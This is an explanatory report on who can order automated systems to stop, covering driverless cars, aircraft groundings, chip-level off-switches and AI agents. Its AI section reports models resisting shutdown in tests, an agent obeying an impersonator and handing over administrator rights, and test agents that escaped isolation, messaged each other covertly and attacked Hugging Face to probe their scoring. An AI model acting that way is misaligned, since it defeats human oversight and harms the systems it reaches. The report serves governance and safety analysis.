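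The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) sets out the procedure. TxDMV must first describe the problem and give the company a reasonable period to correct it. If the company does not certify that it has corrected the problem, TxDMV issues a decision. The company has ten days to request a review, and TxDMV has ten more to complete it. If the correction period is two weeks, a restriction might not take effect until 34 days after the first notice (14 + 10 + 10).

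The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend an authorisation immediately only when a company fails to keep its documents up to date. It cannot do so on the grounds that a fleet is driving dangerously, although police can still stop individual cars.

Texas also makes restarting easier. TxDMV must promptly lift a suspension once the company corrects the problem and certifies the fix. If the company appeals, a separate state office must hold a hearing within 60 days of the final decision, or the authorisation is automatically restored. An outside hearing is fairer to the company than California's internal one. But the procedure relies heavily on the company's account of the problem, and Cruise left the most important fact out of its accounts.

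### Grounding the 737 MAX before anyone knew the cause

The FAA has all four powers over American airliners. It used them cautiously in March 2019, after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March, the day after the crash, and Europe's regulator did the same on 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review gave no basis for grounding the plane.

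The FAA changed its position on 13 March, after newly refined satellite data showed that the Ethiopian aircraft had moved much like the Lion Air one and wreckage gave further evidence of a link. The evidence pointed to a possible shared cause but did not prove one. Investigators did not publish their final report on the Lion Air crash until October.

The FAA's own analysts had estimated in December 2018 that, without a correction, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. China's regulator had less data than the FAA but made the better decision, because even a modest chance that the crashes shared a cause justified a grounding. Another crash would have done far more harm than some weeks of cancelled flights.

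Regulators required much stronger evidence to return the Boeing 737 MAX to service than to ground it, and they made their decisions separately. Europe's regulator approved the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Requiring less evidence for a stop than for a restart makes sense when a wrong restart can kill people. Texas does nearly the reverse with autonomous vehicles. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles must show a danger of serious injury to stop a fleet, but a company can restart by certifying that it has corrected the problem.

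### Britain, Germany and the UN rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility for a car with no driver between two roles. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. A licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. One company may fill both roles.

The Act addresses two weaknesses that the Cruise case exposed. Withholding safety information from the authorities can be a crime, and a taxi-like pilot service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. A city can therefore refuse a service before it starts, which San Francisco could not do. The government aims to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so the main system has no enforcement record yet.

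Germany's 2021 law requires a "technical supervisor" for each driverless vehicle, a person who can deactivate it during operation and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor can work remotely and does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, but must deactivate it without delay if it signals that this is necessary. If a manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must reject it and put itself in a safe state, so the supervisor has more power to stop the vehicle than to make it move.

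Participating countries apply UN technical rules when they approve vehicles. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The driver must be able to override the system by steering, braking or accelerating. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system eventually stops the car.

In January 2026 a UN working group approved a draft regulation for automated driving, including vehicles without a driver, and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. If adopted on schedule, it could take effect around the start of 2027 at the earliest. The UN cannot stop a vehicle or withdraw its approval, so those powers stay with national authorities.

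| | Sets the limit | Orders an emergency stop | Withdraws permission | Allows a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, driverless cars | The company proposes and the DMV approves; emergency officials can close an area | The DMV for a fleet, if there is an imminent hazard | The DMV, or the utilities commission for fares | The agency that acted, once satisfied |
| Texas, driverless cars | The company, within state law; TxDMV can add restrictions | Police for a single car; TxDMV cannot immediately stop a dangerous fleet | TxDMV, after notice and time to correct | TxDMV must agree once the company certifies a correction |
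| United States, airliners | The FAA | The FAA | The FAA | The FAA |
| Britain, driverless cars | The transport minister | The licensed operator on the road | The transport minister | The transport minister |
| Germany, driverless cars | The federal vehicle authority, and the state for the operating area | The technical supervisor | The authority that gave the approval | The same authority; the supervisor can release a waiting car |
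| UN Regulation 157 | The regulation itself | The driver | The national approval authority | The national approval authority |

### A proposed right to override

Companies and public agencies hold nearly all the powers in the table, and residents have none. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes to change this for automated heating, power grids and traffic signals. He notes that existing rules, including the EU AI Act, require human oversight but do not fully specify which outsiders may interrupt a system. His standard has three levels:

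| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | The engineer on duty | An immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| Municipal pause | A designated city official | Unfairness, poor access or poor service beyond an agreed threshold | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | A standing board with community members | Serious, persistent or systemic effects | 30 days |

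An override replaces the automatic policy with a simpler one that engineers have already tested, rather than just switching the system off. Traffic signals, for instance, change to a fixed timetable with a pedestrian phase in every cycle.

One of the thresholds measures how unevenly a system distributes harm:

D = (harm to the group ÷ its normal demand) ÷ (harm to everyone else ÷ their normal demand)

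If people with medical needs lose 6% of their electricity in a power shortage and everyone else loses 5%, D is 1.2, the default threshold. Mushkani expects each city to set its own threshold.

He tested the idea in three simulations with synthetic data:

- In a power shortage, the standard controller cut supply so that D was 5.61. The override brought it down to 0.69. The total shortfall stayed at 76.5 megawatt-hours, but the share falling on customers without special needs rose from 26.8 to 62.3.
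- In a community centre, the heating went down at 8 p.m. although older people stayed until 10. An override removed two hours of discomfort and used another 77 kilowatt-hours.
- On a grid of sixteen junctions, the median pedestrian wait fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, and the average vehicle delay rose by 6 seconds.

These results show that the back-up policies can work as designed, but they provide little evidence of how the people responsible for invoking them would act. In the power simulation, the back-up policy caps the disparity by rule, so the improvement was largely a direct result of the cap. City staff and community groups took part in exercises to refine the thresholds and procedures. There is no evidence yet from a real city on whether a board would act in time or how it would handle a case just above the threshold.

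During the San Francisco power cut, Mayor Lurie could only text Waymo's chief executive about stalled cars. The municipal pause would have let the city give Waymo a binding order, but freezing the cars would have left them in the junctions. The city and Waymo would have needed a tested back-up plan, such as having the cars clear junctions where the traffic lights were out and then park. Mushkani's insistence on preparing such a plan in advance is the strongest part of his proposal.

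His time limits suit the Cruise case less well. A 30-day hold that started on 24 October 2023 would have run out on 23 November, whether or not Cruise had satisfied the DMV. The 737 MAX needed to stay grounded for about twenty months. A deadline keeps officials from neglecting a harmless system and leaving it switched off, but for a machine that may kill someone, the deadline should trigger a review rather than an automatic restart.

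### Local, national or company authority

The case for local authority is that city staff are often the first to learn of a problem and have to deal with its effects. They also know about fires, parades and hospital routes that a distant regulator would miss. But few cities can examine driving software, and a taxi that crosses several city boundaries in an hour could meet conflicting rules. A city council might also use safety powers to protect local taxi drivers from competition.

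A national regulator can deal with a defect across the whole country at once. When California suspended Cruise, people in other states had to rely on the company's own decision to halt its cars there. But national authority helps only if the regulator uses it, and NHTSA's July 2026 letter about blocked emergency crews set no deadline for a solution.

The company can act fastest and has the most information, but it loses revenue while its cars are idle and controls much of the evidence that others need. Waymo took 55 minutes to suspend its service during the power cut, and Cruise withheld the facts that would have justified stopping its fleet.

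The best division of authority depends on how far a stop reaches and what someone has to know to order it. A local official should be able to clear an area for a few hours based on what they can see there. Suspending a whole fleet requires people who can examine software and demand records, so a state or national agency is better suited to order it. The company should be required to stop its own fleet as soon as it finds a serious fault, but it should not decide alone when to restart.

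Legal authority does not help where nobody has built a way to stop the machine. Perez had AI incidents coded for what had prevented a stop. In most cases of physical harm, people lacked the technical capacity to stop the machine rather than the legal power.

### Who pays for a wrongful stop

An order to stop a machine can be reasonable when it is given and still turn out to be unnecessary. In June 1979 the FAA grounded the DC-10 airliner for 37 days after one lost an engine in Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. Investigators traced the damage mainly to a maintenance shortcut that only some airlines used, but airlines that had never used it also lost weeks of flights.

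A company ordered to stop usually bears the loss. American law generally protects the federal government from being sued for damages over officials' discretionary decisions. California's deployment rules give a company a hearing but no compensation, so the speed of the hearing matters. If a fleet of 1,000 cars earns $200 per car per day, a mistaken suspension costs $4.2 million over the 21 days that California allows and $12 million over the 60 days that Texas allows.

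When a manufacturer's fault leads to a stop, its customers can sometimes recover their losses from it. By January 2020 Boeing estimated that the 737 MAX grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, including over $8 billion in compensation and concessions to customers.

European law allows some claims against the state. A Finnish official said on television that an Italian company's vehicle lifts were dangerous, contradicting his ministry's position. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2007 that Finland could be liable if the public would take his statements as official and the breach of EU law was serious enough.

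Making agencies pay for every mistaken stop would discourage them from acting early, as they should have with the 737 MAX. But if agencies never pay, a company can lose its business because of an order that nobody could justify. Under a reasonable compromise, companies would bear the cost of short emergency stops as part of using public roads, and the agency would pay for a longer stop if it could not produce adequate evidence at a prompt, independent hearing.

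## Stopping AI models and software agents

A software agent usually depends on several companies, each of which can stop only its own part. By contrast, when a regulator suspends a driverless taxi fleet, one company can stop every car.

### Why an agent has no single switch

Suppose a shop uses an agent to reorder stock. An AI company runs the language model that reads the sales figures and decides what to buy. The model only produces text, so a separate program places the orders on the supplier's website. That program runs on a server the shop rents from a cloud company. The program also holds the agent's credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys for the shop's email, bank and supplier accounts.

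Perez points out that this division makes the agent easier to stop. The model's output has no effect until the program carries it out, and the program is ordinary software. Someone can revoke the program's password, close its account or cut its connection without the model's cooperation. This matters because some models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, although Perez found only two comparable cases among more than 1,200 reported incidents.

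The table adapts Perez's list of the places where someone can act:

| Where someone can act | Who usually controls it | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The AI company | New decisions | The program can still carry out instructions it already has |
| Credentials | The shop, or the bank or supplier that issued them | Use of that account | The program may use another account |
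| Tool permissions | The shop | Use of one tool, such as payments | The program may retry or find another tool |
| Cloud account | The shop or the cloud company | The program | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| Chips | The data centre; with new hardware, a chipmaker or regulator | All work on those chips | Work on other chips |
| Power supply | The data centre or the electricity company | All equipment on that supply | Equipment elsewhere, though the cut may destroy the agent's records |

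If the shop's agent has already ordered a thousand crates of milk, the supplier will deliver them unless someone cancels the order.

The sequence of shutdown steps matters too, as it does in a chemical plant. If the AI company blocks the model first, orders already waiting in the program still go out. If the shop shuts down the server first, it may lose the record of what the agent bought. A better plan is to suspend the bank and supplier credentials, pause the program, save its records and then cancel the unwanted orders by hand.

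An agent can also act before anyone can carry out that plan. Perez proposes a compulsory delay for actions that are hard to reverse. A bank might hold a transfer for a set time, or a storage company might keep deleted files recoverable. He would limit the delay to actions that could do enough harm to justify it, and make exceptions where waiting would be dangerous.

### Who may give the command

An agent that obeys every stop command is also unsafe. Perez describes an agent that took orders from a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. It shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrator privileges. A system outside the agent should therefore check who sent a stop command.

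When several companies each control part of an agent, somebody also has to coordinate them. The Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading between computers in 2008, posed this problem before AI agents existed. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it. A participant later said the group could not force its members to do anything because they would have left. Perez found no law requiring the companies behind an agent to help each other stop it.

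A cloud company is in a good position to act because its billing records already show which chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer whom one cloud company refuses can also divide the work among others. The shop's agent would be harder to find this way because its program looks like other small business software.

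### Off-switches built into chips

Advanced AI models need specialised chips, so some researchers want to put the stop there. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes chips that stop working unless they keep receiving permission. An "off" command could not reach a stolen chip that someone keeps offline, whereas a missing permission takes effect anywhere. The design works as follows:

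1. Each chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls something the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data.
2. A block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
3. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance of operations.
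5. Every operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old licence. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

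This kind of stop is slow. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not halt legitimate work. But a regulator who refused to renew a licence might wait days for the chips to stop. That delay could be acceptable for a stolen data centre but is far too long for an agent emptying a bank account. The allowance also returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so a data centre would need new licences after every power cut.

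The secret keys are another weak point. An attacker could license any number of chips by stealing them, or permanently disable the chips by destroying every copy. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign together. He also accepts that the design must prevent anyone from using the blocks to halt legitimate work or steal data.

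Ansari compares this design with two others. One puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure beside the AI chip. It is easier to protect physically, but the design depends entirely on that processor, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The other adapts the counters that an H100 already uses to measure its own performance. This would be the cheapest option, but also the easiest to defeat because the chip's built-in software can access those counters.

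These controls are still years away. Ansari found no working prototype of a chip that meters its own use for this purpose, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If work began in late 2026, the chips would be widely deployed between about 2032 and 2034. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in a few companies that governments can regulate. More efficient software could also let developers do more with fewer chips, and chips sold before the change would have no switch.

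A determined government with physical possession of the chips might defeat any of these designs. Ansari therefore argues for hardware that reveals tampering, even if it cannot prevent tampering, and compares this approach to the international inspection of nuclear sites.

The hardest objection is about who would sign the licences. A government that signed them for another country's chips could shut down that country's hospitals and banks along with a dangerous AI system. The Norwegian bus operators had the same worry about a manufacturer's remote access. Petrie doesn't settle who should sign, but mentions national regulators or a group of countries under a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks similar questions about a wider "Off Switch" for AI development, including which institution would be in charge, when it should act, and how to keep human hackers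 or an AI system with harmful goals from using the switch.

Even if those questions had good answers, a chip switch would be a poor way to stop one misbehaving agent. It would halt all other work on the same chips, while the agent's program could keep running and call a model elsewhere. The switch is best used against large-scale chip theft or smuggling, the main threat Petrie designed it for.

### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

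In June 2026 the US government ordered an AI company to cut off some of its users, and the company had to cut off all of them. Perez gives this sequence:

- **9 June:** Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted.
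- **12 June:** The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.
- **26 June:** By this date the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos.
- **30 June:** Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5. It had trained a new filter to block a known way round the safeguards, and the government had checked that the filter worked.
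- **1 July:** Fable 5 became available again worldwide, 19 days after the order.

The government cited that method of bypassing the safeguards as its reason for the order, but it published neither the order nor any specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

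The order fit the problem poorly because it covered only foreigners, and an American could have used the same method to get around the safeguards. It was an export control, which governs who may receive a technology rather than whether the technology is safe to run. Anthropic could shut off each model but could not block users by nationality, so the order also cut off the Americans who were using Mythos 5 to defend computer networks.

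The restart was more orderly. It had a clear condition, blocking the known method, and someone outside the company checked the result. No law required either step.

OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model the same month at the government's request, though it objected. The agreements behind the delay were voluntary, so OpenAI could in principle have refused.

### An intrusion with no known source

The next month, a company stopped a group of AI agents without knowing whose they were. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to write to a store of software components that they could all read. They used it as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

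The agents then got out onto the open internet, and between 11 and 13 July about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

Hugging Face's security staff and software agents detected and stopped the intrusion. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

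Hugging Face controlled the systems under attack, so it could act quickly, without getting a court order or identifying the attacker. But it could only shut the agents out of its own computers. Only OpenAI could stop them at their source, and it did not yet know that its agents were responsible. A law letting victims demand that an agent's owner stop it would not have helped Hugging Face that week, because the company did not know who the owner was.

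Perez acknowledges that the case also adds a place to act that was missing from his original list, the agents' shared store. Cutting it off would have left every agent running but removed their means of organising a joint attack.

### The dispute over military use

An AI company can also limit its model by contract, and in early 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department had a dispute over two such limits. The department was already using Anthropic's models on its classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose.

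Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons by themselves. It also argued that AI could combine scattered data about people, enabling a kind of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. The department said it had no plans for either use, that the law already set the boundaries, and that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate.

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of military contracts. Anthropic sued in March.

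In court, the government argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it could not do so once a model was running on the military's own systems. If that is right, the company could not have stopped a forbidden use while it was happening, so the two limits depended on the contract and on how Anthropic had trained the model.

On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a supply-chain designation made under a separate law while it considered the case. Both of these first rulings were provisional.

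Anthropic continued to work with other parts of the government. Perez notes that it ran the restricted release of Mythos 5 with the government. On 29 September, it and five other companies signed a voluntary White House accord that recommends internal controls and outside audits but contains nothing about halting an AI system.

### What stopped harmful AI systems

These prominent cases may not be typical. Perez looked for a broader pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. He took 1,400 incidents and excluded 187 in which AI played only a minor part, leaving 1,213. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports and recorded what had stopped the system in each incident and, if nothing had, whether it could have been stopped.

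In 972 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or official | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic or built-in technical stop | 32 |

A built-in technical stop, the closest thing to a "kill switch", was the least common kind. In an example of the most common kind, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, within a day of its launch, after it began to produce racist messages.

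Among the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an existing one in 340. In the other 632 a stop was possible in principle, but something was missing. Perez divides these into cases where nobody had the legal power to require a stop and cases where nobody had built the technical means:

| Type of harm | Legal power missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
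| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

The COMPAS software, which American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, illustrates a lack of authority to stop a system. It would have been easy to switch off, but the courts that heard challenges to it let its use continue, and no other body intervened.

For systems that act over several steps with little supervision, the technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 cases involved a software agent, and nearly all the others involved vehicles or robots, so they provide limited evidence about software agents.

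### How far to trust the figures

The two models often disagreed. Perez reports their agreement as a percentage and as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Question | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system? | 80% | 0.46 |
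| Was a stop possible? | 60% | 0.32 |

Perez notes that kappa can look too low when most cases fall into one category, as they do for the second question. This explanation applies less to the third question, where the answers were more evenly spread. He settled disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance and by his own judgement. He also rechecked 24 difficult or important cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five of them.

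The division between legal and technical gaps is the least certain result, because there is no measure of how well the coders agreed on it. It also depends on a rule that counted harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. When Perez reclassified as technical the 78 cases where this rule had settled a disagreement, the legal share fell from 80% to 68%. But Claude cited the rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases, and counting all of those as technical would reduce the share to 28%. Many of them may still be legal gaps, since a platform can delete a video once someone has the power to demand it. The result for physical harm is more certain, because few of those cases involve such content.

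The term "stop" is also hard to apply consistently. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its test programme after the death in Tempe as a stop. He excludes a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots a few days after one hit a child, because the harm was already complete. The harm in Tempe was also complete when Uber suspended its programme.

The database makes stops look rarer than they are because it collects things that went wrong, and a company that halts a system before it hurts anyone has little reason to report it. It also over-represents visible harms such as deepfakes. The 80% figure covers only reported incidents, so the share among all dangerous AI systems could be much lower.

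### What AI laws say about stopping

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements to stop a system or service in only seven. Those seven come from the European Union, China, South Korea, Vietnam and California. The count makes such requirements look slightly rarer in law than they are, because thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and several others are voluntary standards or company policies that could not bind anyone.

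Only three of the seven laws cover stopping an AI system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law on information technology, and Vietnam's AI law. The others mostly restrict a service or its use. California's, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence if the customer removes the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal with stopping "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit and policing. Article 14 requires the maker to let a human overseer interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires an organisation using the system to suspend its use, and to tell the maker or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when people follow the instructions.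 These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

Neither article lets a public authority press the stop button. The Act also does not explain what a safe state is for software. The organisation that must judge the risk depends on the maker for most of its information. The shop's ordering agent would probably not count as high-risk, so neither article would apply to it.

Under the Act, national regulators can also order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and a recall can include disabling it. The European Commission can make the developer of a general-purpose model restrict or withdraw the model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

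South Korea's provision is closer to an emergency power. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, user or service provider for an "emergency shutdown" if necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has a good reason not to. But the government can only recommend, not require, that companies build a shutdown function, so a company could receive a request it cannot carry out. The law also doesn't designate a lead agency, which could cause delays in an emergency.

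Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. The authorities can also require a suspension.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but Congress has not passed it. According to Perez, the bill would require developers above a certain size to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a defined incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The developer would also have to preserve the model and its records.

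A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The bill's main weakness is that the Secretary would have to wait for an incident, even if one were clearly about to happen. It would cover only the company that operates the AI system, not the cloud companies or the services that connect an agent to its tools. The bill also sets no conditions for a restart.

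An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and all modified versions under their control. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe when each company would delay or withhold a model, but not how it would halt one already in use.

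Perez would require every company that controls part of an agent to keep a working way to stop that part. A government agency could then order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to halt a specific activity that threatened serious and imminent harm. Each order would state the reasons for it and the conditions for a restart, and would expire after a short time unless the agency showed that it was still necessary.

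As with Mushkani's time limits for city overrides, the conditions for a restart should still apply after an order runs out.
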